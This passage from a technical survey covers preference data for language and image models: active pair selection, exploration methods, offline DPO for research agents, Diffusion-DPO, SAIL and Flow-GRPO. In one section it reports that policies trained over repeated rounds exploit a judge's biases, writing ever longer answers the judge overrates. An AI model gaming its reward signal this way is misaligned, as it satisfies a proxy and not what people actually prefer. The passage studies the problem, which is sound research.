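
All these methods make fresh samples cheaper. When people do the labelling, the larger saving would come from needing fewer labels. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a very large saving from work at Google DeepMind. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in four ways. The offline version collected all its comparisons on the starting model's responses. The periodic version switched to a new generator after every 25,600 comparisons. The online version updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64. The fourth also chose which pairs to send to the judge:

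1. The current model writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. The reward model has 100 small extra networks that share its main body but start from different random weights. Each predicts the probability that one response would beat the other.
3. For each prompt, the judge receives the pair on which these 100 predictions vary most.
4. The verdicts update the reward model, and the reward model's scores update the policy.

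The variance shows whether an average prediction near 50% comes from disagreement among the networks or from responses of similar quality. If all 100 networks predict 50%, the variance is zero, the responses are probably equally good, and a verdict could go either way. If half the networks predict 10% and the other half 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and a verdict would show which half is wrong. In one example, where the task was to classify a comment as positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral".

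Earlier online methods improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Their policy update pushes a response up or down according to its predicted chance of winning minus one-half, so a response with a 70% chance gets a push of 0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. A second change, adding a small positive constant to every push, prevented the deterioration without lowering the learning rate.

The fourth method used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the result the offline version reached with 200,000. At $5 per label, that would save $900,000. The result is also much stronger than that of Oh and colleagues, whose active method had no consistent advantage over random pairs, but the two tests differ in many ways. Oh and colleagues looked for large gaps between DPO's implicit scores, whereas the DeepMind method uses a separate reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. The tenfold gain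 also includes the effects of both online updates and the choice of pairs.

A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback gave all the verdicts in place of people, and the same model judged the final results. Its verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, arrive at once and don't get worse with fatigue. A human team that labels 2,000 pairs in an eight-hour day would finish a batch of 64 about every 15 minutes. To keep the team busy, the system would have to retrain and write 1,024 new responses in the same time.

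#### The thousandfold figure

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion offline ones. They get this by fitting a curve to the win rates:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The tenfold gain was measured on simulated feedback. The thousandfold gain is a forecast that extends the offline curve 5,000-fold, because the offline data ends at 200,000 comparisons. Over that range, a small error in $b$ can change the forecast greatly. To halve the gap between its win rate and 100%, a method needs $2^{1/b}$ times as many comparisons. To use invented values, that is 1,024 times as many if $b$ is 0.1, but only 323 times as many if $b$ is 0.12. The formula also assumes that both methods keep improving towards a 100% win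 rate, although either could level off.

#### Other exploration methods

Theorists have studied the same choice under the name of exploration. Several methods are optimistic, meaning they steer the policy towards responses that might be good but for which there is little data. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show how this can waste labels. Suppose the best answer to a prompt is A, but early rounds happen to sample only B and C. VPO, one of the optimistic methods, can treat B and C as promising because nobody knows how they compare with A. It then samples both responses from the policy that favours them, so the judge keeps comparing B with C and the labels give no information about A. In the worst case, the number of rounds this lasts grows exponentially with the range of the scores divided by $\beta$.

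Drawing the second response from the starting model, as XPO and SELM in effect do, has a different weakness. If that model is poor, the new response nearly always wins, so the verdict is predictable. Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy. They prove that, in a simplified setting with a single prompt and a short list of possible answers, the number of comparisons needed no longer grows exponentially.

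Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a larger bonus to pairs of responses that differ in ways earlier pairs rarely did. They represent the difference between two responses as a list of numbers $\psi$, taken from the model's internal representations, and add up the past differences in a matrix $V$. A new pair's bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}$. Suppose $V$ starts as the identity matrix, and 100 earlier pairs differed only in length and one only in tone, each by one unit. A new pair that differs by one unit in tone then gets a bonus of 0.71, compared with 0.10 for one that differs by one unit in length. The bonus is part of the training objective, so it encourages the policy to write unfamiliar kinds of response, whereas the DeepMind method selects among responses already written.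 Zhang and colleagues report better results than other exploration methods. They assume, for their theoretical guarantee, that the true score is a weighted sum of known features.

### Long tasks

Generation was the smallest item in the budget because the responses were short texts. An agent that researches a question on the web may need many searches before it answers, and each search costs money and takes time. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures for an 8-billion-parameter research agent. Fifty steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes, so the run lasted about a day. Sending many searches at once also risked hitting the search services' rate limits. The paper estimates search fees of more than $2,900 and $4,300 for the full training of two other agents.

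Their alternative collects all the preference data before DPO begins. They fine-tuned the agent on 33,000 worked examples from stronger models. The fine-tuned agent then attempted each task several times, and an AI judge scored the attempts. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in all, which they used for a single run of DPO. The method is offline, but the pairs come from the same checkpoint that DPO starts from, so they are on-policy under the looser definition.

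DPO raised the agent's score on BrowseComp-ZH, a test of difficult web searches in Chinese, from 24.2 to 26.6. That beat WebSailor-32B, a larger agent trained partly online, which scored 25.5. Other results in the same comparison favour online training. WebExplorer-8B, an online-trained agent the same size as the DPO agent, scored 31.8, and online training raised the score of a newer 30-billion-parameter WebSailor from 28.3 to 44.1. However, it lowered DeepDive-9B's score from 15.7 to 15.1.

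OffSeeker lists its search cost during training as zero. That figure leaves out the live web searches made while collecting the examples and the pairs. But those searches only had to be made once, because other developers can train on the released data without repeating them.

### When rounds amplify a judge's bias

Rounds repeat the judge's mistakes along with its good judgements. Suppose a model writes long and short answers equally often, and the judge scores long ones 0.05 points too high. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a long answer by $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65. If each round's model becomes the reference model for the next, the multiplication happens again every time:

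| After round | Long answers, reference model updated each round | Long answers, original reference model kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 73% | 62% |
| 3 | 82% | 62% |
| 4 | 88% | 62% |
| 5 | 92% | 62% |

Keeping the original reference model limits the drift in this example but doesn't remove the bias. In practice, a policy may also learn to produce new kinds of responses that the judge overrates.

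Kim and colleagues, in their work on preserving the reasons behind preferences, tracked how a Mistral model changed over repeated rounds of training. Its answers averaged 901 characters after SFT and 1,409 after DPO on an initial set of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs. After four more rounds, each with 5,000 new prompts, the average was 1,709 with PairRM as the judge and 2,412 when the model judged its own answers through DPO's implicit reward. Both versions also became worse at recognising which of two responses was more honest or more harmless, and the mix of qualities in their answers moved further from its starting point.

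With the instructions that preserved the original mix, the answers averaged only 1,187 characters. Accuracy rose from 47% to 73% on the harmlessness pairs and from 63% to 81% on the honesty pairs. The comparison with PairRM isn't entirely fair, because those rounds used a $\beta$ of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and a weaker penalty lets a model drift further regardless of the judge's faults.

Lanchantin and colleagues saw similar growth in response length. Their reward model gave long answers higher scores, and the online and semi-online models learnt to write longer ones. They therefore chose the checkpoint with the best reward after adjusting for length. Online training on chat prompts raised chat scores but lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. When they trained on chat and mathematics together, with a program checking the mathematics, accuracy reached 57.3% and chat scores were slightly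 higher than with chat prompts alone.

Both studies used the same external judge in every round, so fresh responses added no information about what people prefer. To get that information, Anthropic and Meta had people compare the latest model's responses and retrained the reward model on the results. A developer with an AI judge can do a cheaper version of this by having people label a small sample from each round and updating the judge when its verdicts start to differ from theirs.

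## Preference data for image models

In preference data for image models, the prompt describes a picture and the responses are images. Image models generate responses differently from language models, which changes the mathematics of training.

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to predict the noise at each stage. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and, guided by the prompt, removes a little at a time, often over 20 to 50 steps. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. The probability of a finished image is harder to compute because many different sequences of noisy images could have led to it, and as Liu, Shao and colleagues explain, an exact calculation would have to cover all of them. DPO and PPO both need that probability,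 so researchers had to find substitutes.

### The main datasets

Two early datasets recorded the choices of people who were making images for themselves. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used the downloaded history of a public Discord channel where a bot ran Stable Diffusion, an open image model. A user typed a prompt, the bot returned up to four images, and the user sent one back for refinement. The paper treats that image as the chosen response. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices through a web app that shows two images for the user's prompt. The user picks one or declares a tie, and a new image replaces the rejected one.

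Other teams recruited annotators. In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), annotators ranked between four and nine images for each prompt. HPD v2, the dataset from *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), includes photographs as well as images from nine models. In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), annotators made four separate judgements of each pair of images. HPD v3, from *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), combines annotators' judgements with the choices of people using Midjourney, a commercial image generator.

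| Dataset | Prompts | Images | Comparisons | Source of the images | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Preference Score (Discord) | 25,205 | 98,807 | 25,205 choices, mostly one image out of four | Stable Diffusion | 2,659 Discord users |
| ImageReward | 8,878 | About 50,000 | 136,892 | Stable Diffusion | Trained annotators |
| Pick-a-Pic, first version | 37,523 | About 638,000 | 583,747 | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and early versions of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) | 4,375 app users |
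| HPD v2 | About 108,000 | 433,760 | 798,090 | Nine models, plus photographs | 57 contractors |
| Multi-dimensional Preference Score | 66,389 | 607,541 | 918,315, with four judgements each | Nine models | 198 crowdworkers, including inspectors |
| HPD v3 | More than 100,000 | 1.08 million | 1.17 million | 16 models, plus photographs | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, or Midjourney users |

The number of comparisons overstates the independent information in some of these datasets. The 645,090 training comparisons in HPD v2 come from only 107,515 rankings of four images, each by one annotator. Pick-a-Pic has many repeated prompts because a user can make many comparisons in a row with the same prompt. Wu, Hao and colleagues found that prompts occurring more than 50 times make up only 4.7% of its distinct prompts but account for 34.9% of its records. Kirstain and colleagues gave records with frequent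 prompts less weight when they trained a scoring model, PickScore, on the data.

### Cleaning the prompts

ImageReward, HPD v2 and the multi-dimensional dataset all take prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection from the same Discord community. Members of that community had learnt which words worked well with Stable Diffusion. About 15% of the prompts name the artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% include "artstation", a website where artists show their work. These words may have no effect on a model whose training data didn't include them. Some prompts are also contradictory, such as those for a hyperrealistic Renaissance oil painting, so raters can't easily tell whether an image matches.

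Wu, Hao and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each DiffusionDB prompt as one clear sentence with fewer style words, which also reduced the number of sexual or otherwise unsafe prompts. A prompt for a Renaissance oil painting of the goddess Isis in the style of two named artists became "The image depicts a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis." The new sentence doesn't mention a painting, so the raters judged images against a simpler request than the user had made. The dataset can't show how well a model handles style instructions that ChatGPT removed.

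The other teams paid more attention to the mix of subjects. Zhang and colleagues had people sort 59,396 prompts into seven categories and discard the incoherent ones, which left 52,057. GPT-4 then wrote more prompts for the rare categories, which gave raters more chances to compare unusual subjects. After another check, the total was 66,389. Ma and colleagues wanted their photographs to reflect what people ask for, so they matched the proportions of 12 categories to those in JourneyDB, a collection of prompts and generated images.

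### What the raters judge

An image can match its prompt without looking good, and vice versa. Xu, Liu and colleagues asked annotators to rate each image for its match to the prompt, fidelity (for instance, whether a person has distorted limbs) and harmlessness before ranking the images overall. In the multi-dimensional dataset, three annotators scored each pair for beauty, detail, match to the prompt and overall quality.

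A single overall choice combines these qualities without recording how much each one counted. Suppose the prompt asks for two boats on a river, and two raters agree on every separate score but weigh them differently:

| Image | Beauty | Match | Overall if beauty counts for 70% | Overall if match counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a splendid sunset, but only one boat | 5 | 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
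| B: dull light, two boats | 3 | 4 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Raters may disagree when one image is more attractive and the other shows the number of boats the prompt asked for. If most raters prefer the more attractive image, training can teach the model to ignore the number of boats. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes scored the more attractive image higher even though it followed the prompt less closely.

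Users also know things about their own requests that outside raters don't. When Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict app users' choices, these raters scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing and 70.5% for PickScore. This measure gives half a point for some ties. For the Discord data, people identified the user's choice 42.0% of the time, compared with 26.1% for guessing.

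As with text, raters disagree more when the images are similar in quality. In HPD v2, they agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but on only 65.2% of those between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. About 20% of the pairs in the multi-dimensional dataset come from a single model, and these may be even harder to judge.

Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5% for HPD v3, compared with 59.9% for HPD v2. To qualify, their annotators had to match professional artists' judgments on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. This probably screened out careless raters, but it may also have excluded people whose taste differs from the artists'. HPD v3 also covers a wider range of quality, which makes some comparisons easier.

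Of the six datasets, only ImageReward has separate ratings for harm. Kirstain and colleagues blocked prompts with certain phrases and banned users who made unsafe images, and Wu, Sun and colleagues removed images that the bot's safety detector flagged. This filtering makes the data safer to publish but leaves few comparisons that could train a model to prefer a harmless image to a harmful one.

### Diffusion-DPO

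Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, adapts the DPO loss to models that can't supply the probability of a finished image. Liu, Shao and colleagues give the derivation, which has three main steps:

1. Replace the probability of the image with the probability of a whole path from noise to image. This is a product with one term for each denoising step.
2. Move the average over paths outside the logistic function. The result is an upper bound on the original loss, and training can now use one randomly chosen step at a time.
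3. Get the noisy image for that step by adding noise to the finished image, since sampling the paths by which the model could have reached it is too expensive.

After these steps, the loss depends only on how well the policy and the reference model predict the added noise. *SAIL* writes the implicit reward of an image $y$ for a prompt $x$ as:

$$s(x,y) \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y_t,x,t)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t,x,t)\rVert^2\Big)$$

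Here $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the image, $y_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the policy's and the reference model's predictions of the noise. The score is positive if the policy's error is smaller than the reference model's. The loss is $-\log\sigma(s_w - s_l)$, as in ordinary DPO.

Suppose the reference model has an error of 0.1000 on both images in a pair. After some training, the policy's error is 0.0998 on the chosen image and 0.1002 on the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 5,000, the value used in *SAIL*, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, and the predicted preference for the chosen image is 73%. With such a large $\beta$, tiny differences in error affect the prediction noticeably. As with text, the loss can also fall when the policy gets worse on both images.

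The third step makes the data slightly off-policy even if the model being trained made both images, because the noisy versions don't come from the model's own denoising. D3PO, a variant, uses the model's own denoising steps instead. Diffusion-DPO also assumes that a preference between two finished images applies equally at every denoising step, although different steps affect different aspects of the picture. Later methods therefore use separate preferences for each step. Despite these approximations, the Stable Diffusion 3 team applied Diffusion-DPO to its large base models.

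The usual training set is the second version of Pick-a-Pic, which has 851,293 pairs and 58,960 prompts after ties are removed. Researchers often use it to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 or the finished SDXL. The images are off-policy for both models, but some come from Dreamlike Photoreal, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and others come from early versions of SDXL.

### When the model is better than the dataset

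A dataset that improves one model can make a newer one worse. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on Pick-a-Pic images greatly improved the preference scores of Stable Diffusion 1.5 but lowered those of SDXL. The paper attributes this partly to the images being much better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's own but worse than those of the finished SDXL.

Preference pairs are less sensitive to this problem than imitation is. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) compares versions of SDXL trained on Pick-a-Pic v2, using five automatic scores on each of three sets of prompts. Fine-tuning raised 10 of the 15 scores and lowered the other five, a milder result than the decline reported in *Diffusion-RPO*. Diffusion-DPO raised 14 and lowered the other by 0.0002. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the ImageReward score rose from 0.51 to 0.58 with fine-tuning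 and to 0.76 with Diffusion-DPO.

This fits the delta-learning results for text, where training on pairs of weak responses could improve a model even though imitating those responses made it worse. However, the image results all rely on scores from other models, and one of these, PickScore, was trained on Pick-a-Pic itself. It may therefore reward SDXL for matching the preferences of that dataset's users.

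Comparisons between older images can't provide everything a better model needs. If no image in a dataset shows a convincing hand, raters can only choose between bad hands. Many of their choices may also concern faults that a newer model no longer makes. Scoring models trained on the old images have the same limitation.

Ma and colleagues designed HPD v3 to fill it. They noted that HPD v2 had no images from models newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0, so they added images from ten more recent models, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. They also collected 331,955 images from Midjourney's Discord server, where users pick one of four. To represent quality beyond what generators could reach, they added photographs in this way:

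1. They gathered photographs from the internet and kept the 10% in each category that an automatic scorer rated most beautiful. This left 57,759.
2. Models that can read images wrote a description of each photograph.
3. Image generators used these descriptions as prompts.
4. Annotators compared images with the same prompt, including photographs with generated images.

Photographs are a sensible target for realism, but not for a fantasy painting or a cartoon. If the photograph nearly always won, a model could also learn to copy camera effects such as blurred backgrounds instead of whatever the raters valued. The choice wasn't always obvious, at least in HPD v2, where raters agreed with one another on only 66% to 71% of comparisons between photographs and images from the four models in its training set.

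Ma and colleagues used HPD v3 to train a scoring model, HPSv3, which they then used to select the best of many generated images. These uses don't show whether training a current generator with Diffusion-DPO on the new pairs would improve it more than training it on Pick-a-Pic. New models will eventually surpass the generators in HPD v3, although the photographs should stay useful for longer.

### SAIL: pairs from the model's own images

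Instead of updating a dataset, a developer can have the current model make new images. In *SAIL*, the model also ranks them, so the method needs no separate reward model:

1. Diffusion-DPO trains the model on 50,000 human-labelled pairs, about 6% of Pick-a-Pic v2.
2. The trained model makes eight images for each of 10,000 to 20,000 new prompts.
3. It ranks them by the implicit reward, averaged over ten random draws of noise. The best and worst form a pair.
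4. The model trains on a mixture of these pairs and the original human ones, then starts the next round.

The table compares SAIL with Diffusion-DPO on all of Pick-a-Pic v2. All the scores are for Pick-a-Pic test prompts:

| Model and training | PickScore | ImageReward | Beauty | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.62 | −0.01 | 5.38 | 26.21 |
| Diffusion-DPO, all pairs | 21.07 | 0.21 | 5.48 | 26.57 |
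| Diffusion-DPO, 50,000 pairs | 20.80 | 0.07 | 5.42 | 26.38 |
| SAIL, three rounds | 21.00 | 0.23 | 5.49 | 26.75 |
| SDXL | 22.13 | 0.69 | 6.04 | 26.80 |
| Diffusion-DPO, all pairs | 22.59 | 0.93 | 6.02 | 27.27 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 50,000 pairs | 22.40 | 0.87 | 6.04 | 27.08 |
| SAIL, two rounds | 22.51 | 0.98 | 6.16 | 27.32 |

SAIL did better on every score except PickScore, but most of the differences are small and the table gives no margins of error. Much of the saving in labels for SDXL was also possible without its own images, since the first 50,000 pairs alone brought 59% to 74% of the full dataset's gain on the three scores that dataset improved. Pick-a-Pic's repeated prompts may partly explain why the remaining 800,000 pairs added so little.

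A second experiment gives stronger evidence that training on the model's own images helps. It started with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 already trained with Diffusion-DPO on all the human pairs, then added two rounds of SAIL. The ImageReward score rose from 0.21 to 0.43, and the other three scores also improved. Some of this gain could come from the extra training or the new prompts, since no version was trained for the same number of additional steps on the old pairs.

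The rounds contain no new human judgements, so the model can reinforce its own mistakes. Without the human pairs in the second round, PickScore fell slightly from its first-round value, and images from different starting noise began to look alike. Using an outside scorer that measures only beauty gave a higher beauty score than SAIL after one round (5.53 compared with 5.46), but lower ImageReward and HPSv2 scores.

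### Online reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can avoid computing the probability of the finished image by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. Researchers first did this with diffusion models. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) extended it to flow-matching models, which are newer and learn a direct route from noise to image.

Flow-matching models normally have no randomness after the starting noise, so there is nothing to explore along the way. Flow-GRPO adds noise at each step and adjusts the route so that, in theory, the overall distribution of images stays the same. The next noisy image then follows a bell curve around the model's prediction, and its probability is easy to compute. For each prompt, the model makes 24 images, and GRPO compares their rewards:

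$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

If four images have rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, their values of $A$ are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the steps that led to the first image more likely and those that led to the last one less likely.

Liu, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three tasks, with and without a KL penalty:

| Task | Source of the reward | Before | Without penalty | With penalty |
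|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct objects, colours and positions (GenEval) | Object detector | 63% | 95% | 95% |
| Correct text in the image | Text recognition | 59% | 93% | 92% |
| Human preference | PickScore | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 |

The penalty hardly affects the target scores, but it prevents damage elsewhere. After GenEval training, a measure of image quality on other prompts fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it. After PickScore training without the penalty, the model produced nearly the same image from different starting noise, a loss of variety that the quality scores didn't reveal.

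Only the third task uses human preferences, and it gets them through PickScore rather than from people judging the new images. PickScore was trained on people's choices between images from much older models, so the human comparisons behind the reward are off-policy even though the new images are on-policy. Later work still depends on the same data. *V-GRPO* (2026) trains on Pick-a-Pic for its preference experiments, and its rewards include PickScore and HPSv2.1.

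### The cost of denoising

Generating 24 images for one prompt takes 960 denoising steps at the model's normal 40 steps per image. Liu, Liu and colleagues cut this to 240 by using ten steps per image during training, while keeping 40 for the final model. Training became more than four times as fast and reached the same reward. Using five steps brought no consistent further gain.

Images generated in ten steps have blurred details and shifted colours, but GRPO depends only on which images in a group are better. Training on them also makes the data slightly off-policy, since the final model will generate its images in 40 steps. In these experiments, this difference did little harm.

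Xu, Liu and colleagues found another shortcut when they saw that their reward model, ImageReward, could distinguish good images from bad ones after about 30 of 40 steps. Their training method, ReFL, therefore stops at a random point in the last ten steps, predicts the finished image directly and adjusts the image model to raise its score. This adjustment uses the gradient of the score with respect to the image, so the score has to come from a neural network and can't come directly from a person.

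*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists faster successors to Flow-GRPO. TempFlow-GRPO reached 97% on GenEval in 3,800 training steps, compared with 95% in 5,600 for the original. AWM matched Flow-GRPO on all three tasks and reportedly ran 8 to 24 times as fast.

Reusing older images can also save time. *OP-GRPO* (2026) trains partly on samples from earlier versions of the model and matched Flow-GRPO with 34.2% as many training steps on average. Its Flow-GRPO runs lasted 1,600 steps, so the comparison doesn't show how the two methods would fare in a longer run. Moderately old samples also often worked well for language models.

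### Comparing on-policy and off-policy images

Liu, Liu and colleagues also directly compared fresh and stale images. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DPO on groups of the same size, pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring images in each group. The starting model made all the images for the offline version, while the generator for the online version was updated to the latest weights every 40 steps. Online DPO did better than offline DPO on both tasks they tested, human preference and GenEval, and Flow-GRPO did better than either. They published the comparison as graphs without exact figures.

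The offline images in this test come from the starting checkpoint, so the result concerns the age of the images. The result agrees with the language-model experiments in which fresh responses beat a fixed set, and it shares some of their weaknesses. In the preference task, PickScore both supplied the reward and measured success. Liu, Liu and colleagues describe a search for the best $\beta$ for online DPO but mention none for the offline version.

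Evidence about other models' images is less direct. Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved by imitating images from Pick-a-Pic, while SDXL gained little or got worse. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that a weaker language model benefited more from outside responses than a stronger one did, but they used DPO rather than imitation.

SAIL's advantage over Diffusion-DPO can't be attributed to the source of the images alone either, because SAIL also used different prompts, replaced most of the human judgments with the model's own, and chose the best and worst of eight images, whereas Pick-a-Pic users compared two at a time. Li and Khashabi's more controlled test on text found almost no difference between the two sources. A similar test for SDXL would use one scoring model to form pairs from equal numbers of SDXL's own images and other models' images.
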